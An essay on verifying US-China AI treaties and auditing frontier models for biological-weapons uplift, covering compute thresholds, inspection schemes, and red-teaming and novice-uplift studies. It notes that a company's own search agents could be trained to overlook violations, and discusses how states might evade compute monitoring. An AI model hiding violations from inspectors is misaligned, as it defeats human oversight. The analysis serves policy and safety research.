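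The draft treaty treats biological design tools leniently. Article VIII exempts drug discovery from the research restrictions, and Article IV allows exceptions for medical technology, even above the main limit. A large biology model would still need approval, but the exemptions favour the kind of model that weapons auditors would most want to examine.

An institute working under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would assess weapons risks directly. It would need to be convinced that a model posed no unacceptable risk from malicious use, and it could inspect the model's internals periodically during development. It could also demand a safety case, a structured argument from the developer that the risks stay below a set level. These are much better tools for measuring uplift. But the treaty does not define "unacceptable", and Britain's institute has warned that current evaluations cannot certify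 a system as safe.

### Counting inputs or testing capabilities

Counts of chips and computing operations suit a treaty between rivals because two governments can agree on what 10²⁴ operations means, and American and Chinese inspectors should get roughly the same total from the same records. The count is also available before training starts, when stopping a dangerous model is still easy. Capability tests come later and need judgement. Scholefield and colleagues point out that a small change in a test's wording can alter the result considerably, which would make it easy for a government to dispute a finding it disliked.

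For weapons design, however, a count can only help inspectors choose which models to test, so the threshold has to be low enough to include the dangerous ones. If it is too low, inspectors will have to examine many harmless models.

The MIRI agreement has a low threshold and strong rights of access, but only a weak focus on weapons. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty has the right tests, but they would apply only to models above a threshold that nobody has chosen. An agreement meant for weapons could combine the monitored range of the first with the tests of the second.

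### A training run just under the threshold

Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10²³ operations, 10 percent below MIRI's main limit. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, the company could repeat the run a year later with the same number of operations and get a model that would have needed three times as many a year earlier.

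| Years of progress | What the same run is worth in 2025 terms | Time for 16 H100s to match a 10²⁴ run of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 × 10²³ | 2 years |
| 1 | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 8 months |
| 2 | 8.1 × 10²⁴ | 12 weeks |
| 3 | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 4 weeks |

After one year the run almost matches DeepSeek-V3. The 10 percent margin disappears in about five weeks. The last column is more alarming for inspectors because it covers 16 H100s, the most that anyone can own without declaring them. At first, a cheat with this hardware would need two years to produce a model at the banned level, which is hardly worth trying, but three years later it would take a month.

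Under the MIRI agreement, the company's training run is legal but needs approval. The inspectors would see the code and could reject the run if it used a new algorithm, since developers in the monitored range may use only methods on an approved list. They could also demand tests of the finished model. If the improvement came from a method on the list, or from better data, the run would probably go ahead, and the tests would be the main chance to notice that the model had become more dangerous.

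The result under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty depends on the threshold, which the treaty leaves to the institutes. If they also chose 10²⁴, the company would escape all three audits, which cover the model, its security and its management. The authorities might know about the run because a cloud provider would report how much compute the company had bought, but the treaty would not require anyone to test the model. To keep up with improving algorithms, the institutes would have to lower the threshold to about 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and 1.1 × 10²³ after two. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, suggest revising thresholds as often as every couple of months, but even that would be too slow to catch this company at once.

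The MIRI agreement would forbid a slightly larger training run, of 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, unless it had an exemption, even if the model would have no biological capability. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would allow the same run to continue if it passed the tests.

### What Anthropic disclosed

The threefold figure comes from research published in 2024. More recently, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said the total was often far lower.

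This contradicts MIRI's commentary on Article IV, which attributes recent advances "first and foremost" to greater computing resources. Kaplan can see one company's internal records, which the drafters could not, but other companies may have relied more on compute.

The disclosure most weakens the case for high thresholds. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and a California bill that the governor vetoed both set theirs at 10²⁶ operations, so most of the year's Claude models would have been exempt. MIRI's limit is a hundred times lower, so a model could use considerably fewer than 10²⁶ operations and still far exceed it.

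A day after Kaplan's article appeared, backslashN (2026) argued in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the figures were bad news for any agreement that relies on verifying compute, because a hidden, unmonitored cluster might soon be large enough to be dangerous. Another user replied that Anthropic's statement applied to "most" models, so its largest ones may have used more compute.

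The worry seems reasonable based on the drafters' own numbers. If 16 H100s need a week for 10²² operations, 10,000 of them need about four months for 10²⁶. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find a data centre of that size, but they are unsure about one with 1,000 chips, which could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in the same four months.

Kaplan was responding to a different kind of limit, suggested in November by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki proposed that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training and falls with more compute or better algorithms. A company would promise not to pass each limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Using loss would solve much of the problem in the worked example, since the improved run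 would have a lower loss despite using the same compute. But as Kaplan points out, pretraining loss leaves out the later stage of training, which teaches a model to solve scientific problems, among other things. Loss also measures general ability, so a low loss would not show whether a model could help with a weapon.

### The drafters' reply

Scher and colleagues expected the objection about algorithms, so their agreement also restricts research. They argue that AI improves through both compute and algorithms, so limiting only one would let progress continue through the other. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, inspectors would need to watch smaller and smaller clusters until even home computers became dangerous, and Scher and colleagues do not think governments could or should monitor those. A sudden breakthrough would be worse. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design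 behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers research on better AI chips and on ways of spreading training across small, unmonitored sites. The technical body would sort this research into work that governments must monitor and work that they must ban. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work, and place auditors inside some organisations. The drafters think this is feasible because they estimate that the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

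The argument for restricting research on algorithms is sound, and Kaplan's evidence strengthens it. If algorithms have been driving progress, a treaty that ignores them will not hold for long. But a ban on research is much harder to verify than a limit on chips. The drafters concede that a small team with ordinary computers could work on a new approach unnoticed. Their head count also assumes that people do the research, but AI systems increasingly do it themselves, and inspectors cannot track those systems by interviewing former colleagues or checking where they work.

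The reply has another gap for weapons design. The agreement's restrictions apply to general ability, and it encourages research on specific applications such as drug discovery. Someone who found a much more efficient way to train a protein-design model could publish it, and anyone with a small cluster could then use it. The drafters chose this exemption to preserve AI's medical benefits, which is sensible if superintelligence is the only danger.

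Company records might offer a less intrusive way to watch research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log all the compute they use, including the type of work, the user and the model. Auditors could then check what share went into making models more capable. In their example, a slowdown cuts that share from 66 to 20 percent. They think companies could cheat a basic version of the scheme, but extra measures could keep the error to about 6 percent even under strong pressure. That may be accurate enough to show whether a company has slowed down, but it would not rule out a secret weapons project, because 6 percent of a leading company's compute is more than enough to train a specialised biology model.

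### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six largely independent layers of verification, because no single method would convince two rivals that neither was cheating. A state would have to defeat several layers at once. One relies on the chips themselves, two on devices attached to the chips, and three on people.

In the first layer, security features inside the chip would record or limit what it does. These features are vulnerable because the party suspected of cheating owns the chip and can take it apart, and because current chips have security flaws that a government could exploit. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that features able to withstand a state cheating in secret would take two to five years to develop, while weaker versions could be ready in months. More than a year after that estimate, they knew of no significant progress.

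The second layer consists of network taps, which would record traffic between chips so that inspectors could later rerun a sample of the declared work and compare the results. The recordings would contain company secrets and possibly users' private data, and both sides would have to trust equipment that either might have tampered with. Taps capable of this in a large AI data centre still have to be developed and tested against a determined opponent.

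The third layer uses sensors to measure physical signs such as power use. This makes it harder to cheat with false records and reveals fewer secrets, but it gives only a rough picture. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, which helps inspectors tell the two apart. A change in algorithms could remove that difference. Power meters already exist, but reliable methods of interpreting their readings need more research.

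Whistleblowers are the fourth layer, and interviews with staff are the fifth. Governments could start both soon, since these layers need laws and trained interviewers more than new technology. But a state can choose loyal people for a secret project and coach them before an interview. The MIRI agreement also allows the government of a researcher being interviewed to oversee the interview, supposedly to prevent misconduct by the interviewers.

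Intelligence gathering, the sixth layer, is already under way. It works best against large sites. It is often hard to use in a formal accusation because revealing the evidence may expose its source. Scholefield and colleagues similarly rank customs and financial intelligence as the most feasible means of verification, followed by remote sensing, inspections and, last, mechanisms built into hardware.

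The layers also differ in what they could reveal about weapons. Power readings look much the same whether a model is trained on biology or French, and a network tap would help only if inspectors reran the work and examined the data. An employee could tell inspectors that the company had trained a model on dangerous material or hidden a bad test result. The scheme is designed for projects that use thousands of advanced chips, so it could miss many biological design tools.

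## Mutual inspection of AI companies by the United States and China

In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) propose Whole-Lab Inspection, a plan under which the United States and China would place inspectors inside each other's AI companies. Three of the six layers of verification depend on chips or devices that engineers have not yet perfected, but Choussat and Khoja argue that the two countries need not wait for them. Both are researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, and they credit the premise to its director, Dan Hendrycks.

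The plan was published on 5 August 2026, eight days after more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. The plan is meant to enforce a slowdown, mainly by stopping AI systems from designing their successors without effective human oversight. It mentions weapons of mass destruction only among the reasons for slowing down, so it needs some changes before it can serve as a weapons audit.

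### What the inspectors would see

The inspectors would come from the two governments. Some AI companies have voluntarily admitted embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access, but the government inspectors would answer to a rival state. Choussat and Khoja do not specify how many inspectors there would be, which agencies would send them, or whether a host could reject one.

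Inspectors could enter offices and data centres, work alongside the staff, question them, and examine the hardware. They would also have read-only access to the company's internal messages, work logs, code and compute telemetry (the automatic record of what the chips are doing). Choussat and Khoja compare this to what a company's head of information security can see. The inspectors could look at nearly everything but could not start, stop or change anything.

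According to this proposal, inspections need no new technology because the companies already keep the records. Most of them record employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data, and they save logs of experiments to keep track of compute. An inspector mainly needs an account with permission to read these records. There would be too many for people to read, so inspectors could have AI agents search them and pass anything suspicious to a person. Choussat and Khoja would allow either the company's own agents or outside ones that the inspectors trust. The company's agents seem a poor choice, since the company trained them and could have taught them to overlook something.

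To find a violation, inspectors would start with the jobs that use the most compute and ask what each one is for. They would then check the answer against the code, the data and the messages of the people running the job. A false explanation would have to be consistent with all of these, and with what employees say in conversation with inspectors they see every day. Inspectors could also check how long AI agents work without supervision and which abilities the later stages of training are meant to improve.

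Choussat and Khoja's plan covers detection but includes no procedure for disputed findings or penalties for confirmed ones. The MIRI draft treaty at least gives an accused government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint.

### A hidden project to design weapons

Suppose a government secretly asks a leading AI company in its own country to build a model for weapons design. Twenty employees further train one of the company's existing models on specialised scientific material. The company records the work as a pharmaceutical project.

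Inspectors who began with the largest jobs might take a long time to reach this one, because further training can use far less compute than training a model from scratch. Compute would therefore be a poor guide here, although it is a good guide to whether a company is breaking a slowdown. The training data would be more useful. Inspectors could see what it covers, and a biologist or chemist on the team might notice that it did not suit the drug project on the label. The staff might also reveal the project, for instance if colleagues had no idea what the twenty people were working on.

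Inspectors might not be sure whether a model was meant for weapons or medicine. Choussat and Khoja suggest that governments could keep medicine on a list of permitted training subjects, and some of the data useful for vaccines would also be useful for biological weapons. The inspectors would have to question the developers, test the model and judge its purpose. They would probably have a much better chance of identifying weapons work than anyone relying on power readings or satellite pictures, but only if they included experts in both weapons and AI.

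A government that expected inspectors would be foolish to run a weapons-design project at an AI company. It could copy the model's weights to a military laboratory and do the further training on its own computers. Inspectors might notice the transfer in the network logs, but they would be unable to inspect the work that followed.

Choussat and Khoja propose looking for hidden projects by counting chips. Very few companies make advanced AI chips, so the two countries could demand those companies' production and sales records and compare the total with the chips at declared sites. Satellite images and electricity use would provide a further check. This should expose a large rival to the declared companies, but it could miss a smaller project. If a country had a million H100s and inspectors accounted for 99 percent of them, the missing 10,000 would still be enough for a training run of 10²⁶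 operations. Further training of a stolen or copied model would need far fewer chips.

### The inspectors who lived at Votkinsk

Two rival states have kept inspectors at each other's factories before. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, 2026). Soviet inspectors did the same at a Hercules company plant in Utah.

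American inspectors were at the Votkinsk factory because satellite pictures could not show which type of missile was leaving it. The treaty banned the SS-20, an intermediate-range missile with three warheads, but allowed the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that Votkinsk continued to assemble. The first stages of the two looked alike from outside. The United States had no equivalent factory, so the treaty let the Soviet side monitor the Utah plant, which had made motors for the banned Pershing II missile.

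Neither group of inspectors had the right to enter the assembly halls or read the factory's files. They stayed at the perimeter and the gate, where they could stop any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, measure it and look inside. At Votkinsk they could also use an X-ray scanner on the missile canisters and, eight times a year, have one opened. In March 1990, during a dispute over how the scanner should work, the Soviet side drove missiles out of the gate without a scan. The two governments then agreed on a procedure and the inspections continued.

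Resident inspection ran from the summer of 1988 to May 2001, continuing for nearly a decade after the Soviet Union dissolved. Other teams visited bases and watched crews destroy 2,692 missiles. The treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of fielding a banned cruise missile. Inspectors at the Votkinsk gate would not have seen that missile even if they had stayed, because a different manufacturer made it.

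### Missiles at a gate and models on a server

Some features of the INF Treaty's inspections would carry over well to AI companies. The treaty had two main parties with roughly equal reasons to want inspections. Each hosted the other's inspectors, so a country that mistreated them risked the same treatment of its own. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 and found that in two-party treaties, the parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time. The number of sites would be manageable too, since only a few companies in each country train frontier models.

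Model weights are harder to account for than missiles. An SS-20 was about sixteen metres long and had to leave the factory by road or rail, whereas a model's weights can be copied over a network, leaving the original in place. Inspectors could confirm that the Soviet Union had destroyed a missile by watching it burn, but they cannot confirm by observation that a company has deleted every copy of a model's weights.

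The Americans at Votkinsk could also do their job knowing almost nothing about how Soviet engineers built missiles, because they only had to measure what came out. Someone looking for a weapons-design project has to read the code, data and messages to understand what the engineers are doing. So Whole-Lab Inspection proposes that a host accept far more than either side accepted in 1987. Choussat and Khoja draw a broader comparison with the American and Russian inspectors who visited each other's bases, but those inspectors only had to count warheads.

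Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, whereas arms inspectors have often had to decide whether a particular thing is present. They also expect the rules to become outdated quickly, because AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. The Votkinsk mission lasted 13 years, which would cover at least six such cycles. Recruiting inspectors would also be hard, because those at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn between $500,000 and $3 million.

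### Theft, spying and hidden sites

One objection is that inspectors would steal the companies' secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that a determined state can steal them anyway. Employees change jobs, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on their company's messaging system. A foreign government could also bribe or threaten insiders, hack the network, or plant spyware in hardware before delivery. On this view, a country that raced ahead would soon leak its methods to its rival, so it would lose little by allowing inspection.

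Inspection could expose more of an AI company's work than espionage does. A spy usually gets fragments, often late and at some risk of arrest, whereas an inspector with a login could read the whole project as it developed. The country with the better methods would also have more to lose. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government that believes this will not easily agree to show its rival how the leading models work, and export-control and constitutional law would limit what it could show.

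Model weights are easier to protect than methods. Choussat and Khoja do not list weights among the things inspectors could read, and an inspector would learn little from looking at billions of numbers. Inspectors could test a model on the company's own servers and take away only the results. But the methods are in the code and messages, which inspectors must read to find a false label. Managed access, which lets a host hide unrelated secrets during an inspection, would protect some of this material, but a dishonest host could also use it to hide the weapons project.

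Inspectors could spy on much more than AI. A company's messages might reveal its work for the armed forces, its customers' business, or which employees have debts and grievances. Fear of spying has spoiled agreements before. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, writes that in early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on a comprehensive nuclear test ban differed only on the number of on-site inspections each year. Washington wanted seven, and Moscow, which suspected that the inspectors would be spies, offered three. The treaty they signed that summer did not ban underground tests.

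The INF rules are a partial solution, since they capped the number of inspectors and kept them at the gate with escorts. An AI company could also cap the number of inspectors, and it could log every file they opened to make wholesale copying easier to notice. But keeping the inspectors at the gate would sacrifice the plan's main advantage.

Hidden sites abroad are a harder problem than hidden sites at home. Chinese companies can rent computing power from data centres in other countries, and AsiaOne reports that the US Commerce Department moved to restrict this in November 2026. A chipmaker's sales records would show which data centre bought the chips but not who was renting them or why. Inspectors would need the consent of the country where the data centre stands to find out, and an agreement between Washington and Beijing would not provide that consent. China is also building its own chip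 industry, so inspectors would need access to the records of Chinese chip factories as well as those of American suppliers.

Choussat and Khoja suggest that if either country refused inspection, the other could slow its AI development through export controls, sabotage of key suppliers, or cyberattacks on its training runs. This is in tension with the rest of their argument, because they warn that retaliatory sabotage could escalate into a wider conflict and propose inspection as a way to avoid that.

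### The countries left outside

Under a two-country agreement, Britain, France or India would have to trust what the United States and China told them about the inspectors' findings. The two governments might prefer to settle a violation quietly, especially if publicity would embarrass both. The agreement would also give nobody access to developers in other countries, even though the victims of a biological weapon could be anywhere.

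Andersson Sundén and colleagues think an AI treaty with many parties would need a new organisation with its own inspectors. Among the treaties they studied, those with many parties used an institution's inspectors 47.4 percent of the time, about ten times the rate for two-party treaties. Hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate, and governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political. The proposed organisation would continuously monitor electricity, chip exports and cloud computing use, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. An anomaly in the compute data would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, because states have tended not to request one against a country with a powerful protector.

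Starting with two countries still has some merit, because no wider treaty could inspect the leading American and Chinese companies without the consent of both governments. An agreement between them could begin sooner and admit other countries later. In the treaty data, all ten clauses against interfering with the other side's satellites and similar monitoring, and all seven bans on concealment, come from two-party agreements. Similar clauses for data centres are worth adopting at once, and Washington and Beijing could do so without letting foreigners into any laboratory.

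### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

The official talks are at a much earlier stage. During a visit to China in May 2026, President Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two sides had held the first session by 24 September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), published during Xi's return visit to Washington. The same day, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", referring to the US Department of Justice, according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026).

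The visit nevertheless produced two written commitments. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists, as a single item, a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for the governments to communicate about AI incidents. The White House published nearly identical wording, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), but called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

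Neither text mentions inspections, audits or weapons. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. A government could usefully warn the other that terrorists had got help with weapons from a model, but the other government would have no way to check the warning and no right to ask about unreported incidents.

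Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Guardrails that each country applied on its own would not give either the right to inspect the other. Trump also warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

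China's published account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention guardrails. It says Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The Chinese account omits this too, and neither government has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

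The two governments have agreed to talk but have not yet agreed on any limit that inspectors could verify. Some specialists think talks should come before limits. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the dialogue to aim for constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that this would turn talks about reducing risk into something like an arms-control negotiation.

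Both governments are gaining the power to make their companies cooperate with inspections. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle* describes how US officials use export controls to decide which models companies may release, and how China is moving to require its most capable models to be closed. A government with that much control could order a company to admit inspectors. But both governments have tightened control partly to keep their best models away from foreigners, which may make them reluctant to admit each other's inspectors.

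### Unofficial agreement on biological risks

Specialists outside government have made more progress, at least on biology. In February 2026, after a series of unofficial talks, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association published their *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation*, which sets out seven priorities for keeping modern biology out of the hands of non-state actors.

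Several of the priorities concern AI. The two organisations want countries to assess emerging biological risks together, including those from AI, and to invest in technical protections for AI systems used in biology. They also call for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA and RNA orders and the customers who place them. This would add a check before a computer design could be turned into a physical organism, whichever model produced the design. Another priority is to guard against mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones, which both organisations say nobody should create.

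The statement does not mention state weapons programmes or the inspection of AI companies. Those omissions probably made it easier to sign. Both countries can support measures against terrorists without admitting that either might cheat, but mutual inspection assumes that one of them might. The signatories represent two organisations and cannot commit their governments.

Unofficial talks can still help prepare for inspections. Tsinghua University's CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, has held 14 rounds of talks on AI and international security with the Brookings Institution since October 2019, and the two have produced three reports on terminology. Inspectors from the two countries would have to agree on what a rule's terms meant before they could report a violation to both governments. The joint risk assessments that NTI and CACDA propose could help American and Chinese biologists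 agree on what counts as dangerous help with weapons from a model, and on how to test for it, before either government had to decide whether to let the other's inspectors in.

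## What an audit of a frontier model would examine

Before American and Chinese biologists could audit each other's AI models, they would have to agree on which tests to run. They could start with the tests AI companies already use, since some companies publish the results. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) describes how the company assessed a recent model, Claude Mythos 5.1.

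### Two thresholds and a version that does not refuse

Anthropic offers the model in two forms with the same weights. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.1, which has extra filters on biology and cybersecurity. Customers Anthropic has vetted can use Mythos 5.1, which relaxes some of those filters. Anthropic ran its weapons tests on Mythos to find out what the underlying model can do.

Anthropic compared the results with two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. A model reaches CB-2 if it could replace the world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon. Anthropic was not sure that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but decided to treat it as if it had, and concluded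 that it fell short of CB-2.

Neither definition contains a number, so the testers had to decide what counts as significant help. For each automated test, Anthropic sets a score above which it calls the result notable. It then weighs those results with the opinions of experts who have used the model. The final verdict is a judgement, and other reasonable people could reach a different one from the same evidence.

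Anthropic ran several of the tests on an earlier "helpful-only" version of the model, with the refusals removed so that they would not count as wrong answers. Even this version sometimes refused or did poorly on dangerous biology tasks, although Anthropic does not think this changed its conclusions. It also suspects that some of the model's faults are worse in the helpful-only version than in the released one, so an auditor would want to test both.

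### Question sets and agent tasks

The cheapest kind of test is a set of questions written by experts. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of multiple-choice questions with images about practical laboratory problems. Experts scored 0.22 out of 1 on average, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was already outperforming 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Leading models have been beating experts on this kind of test for well over a year, so it is not much help in deciding which of them need stronger protections.

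The scores also depend on how the testers run the questions. When Anthropic recently updated its version of the virology test, two of its models switched order. Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55, and Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, and it is probably right, but two governments that disagreed about which model was more dangerous could each have cited a genuine result.

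Agent tasks are closer to real work because the model has to plan and carry out a long job using software tools. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two tasks about planning how to obtain a virus, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. It did worse on a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, meeting all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic plans to drop that test because the automatic grader may pass designs that would fail in a laboratory and reject some that would work.

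The tests for CB-2 assess whether a model can design something new. In one, the model receives measurements of some RNA sequences without being told what they do, and must predict the scores of other sequences and then design better ones. Since 2018, the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics has given the same challenge to 57 of the best people in the American job market for this work. Mythos 5.1 made eight attempts. Its predictions were typically better than those of 90 percent of the people, and in one attempt they were better than everyone's. Dyno has never published the sequences, so the model cannot have memorised the answers. Anthropic considers this skill necessary but far from sufficient for designing new biological weapons.

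OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that benchmarks built from the charts and images in scientific papers can miss the ambiguity of everyday results. On 6 November 2026, OpenAI introduced a benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks based on raw experimental data.

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested the ability to decide which experiment to do next, a skill that most question sets leave out. It took 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories, gave AI agents everything the scientists had known at the time, and graded the agents' choices against what the laboratory did. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, each meeting about 41 percent of the criteria. With only 20 tasks, the margin of error is wide, from roughly 33 to 49 percent. The grading is also a little harsh, since the laboratory's choice was not necessarily the only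 good one. Even so, these results are much less impressive than the virology scores of models from about the same date.

### Novices with and without AI

None of these tests measures uplift. For that, researchers have to compare people who have AI with people who don't.

The largest effects come from work at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology. Ten had no scientific background and alternated between working with AI and working with only the internet. The other 47 could program, and the researchers assigned each to one condition. Participants attempted eight sets of tasks, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Those using AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those using only the internet. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 2.63 to 6.87, but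 even its lower end is a large effect.

Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four task sets where a comparison was possible. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had plenty of time, so the result is not very surprising. Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often did better alone than when novices used them. The novices evidently asked the wrong questions or failed to recognise good answers.

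Laboratory results look very different. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 77 people, chosen at random, had the internet and leading AI models with the misuse filters turned off, while the other 76 had the internet alone. Participants had to work out for themselves how to do five basic tasks, from measuring small volumes of liquid to producing a harmless virus.

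The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2 percent), as did five without (6.6 percent), so AI made no detectable difference. More people with AI succeeded at growing cells (69 percent, compared with 55 percent without), but this could have been due to chance. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes a lower chance of success, no effect, and more than a doubling.

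So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect. AI may also have helped in smaller ways, since people with AI were more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. But both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, and people with AI became less convinced over the weeks that it was helping them.

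A popular explanation for the participants' failures is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire through laboratory work and that text cannot easily convey. Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND, a think tank, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations and found a simpler cause for some of the failures. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines one task in which participants had to choose the right materials before starting. The original analysis had counted 56 people with AI as choosing correctly, but only 12 of them succeeded. The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had used the wrong materials or the wrong method, often on an AI model's advice. Only 29 had used a combination that could have worked, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41 percent.

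This makes the trial less reassuring. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly worded questions, so a new trial might well find more uplift. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), also from SecureBio, goes further, arguing that inexperience is a weak defence because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. However, the Active Site participants were given a fully equipped laboratory. They did not have to find money, premises or suppliers, avoid attracting attention, or combine the separate tasks into one project. The trial is fairly good evidence of how hard laboratory work is for beginners with 2025 models, but much weaker evidence of whether a beginner could make a weapon today.

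### What trained scientists get from a model

CB-2 is about trained scientists, and the evidence for it is thinner. Anthropic relied heavily on red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and report how far they got. Its panel included experts in virology, biosecurity, and chemical and biological defence. They developed catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its uplift from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means the model offered nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, and 4 means it gave insights that only a world-leading expert could provide.

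The biologists' median score was 2, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists thought it was about as good as consulting a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4. A disagreement that large is a problem with so few raters, so an auditor would have to read the conversations to find out whether the third chemist had asked harder questions, used the model badly, or judged it by a stricter standard.

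Reviewers found the model a reliable partner for literature review but said it seldom produced new ideas. According to Anthropic, its plans were also too optimistic, and it presented guesses as firm figures. It readily corrected itself when challenged, so its mistakes mostly misled people who did not know enough to object. This probably reduces its usefulness to a lone amateur more than to a state laboratory.

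Anthropic also ran a defensive exercise with Frontier Design Group, an outside partner. Five biologists with PhDs, each paired with someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Their teams scored slightly higher overall, but the best team of non-specialists beat one of the specialist teams on every measure, and the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists.

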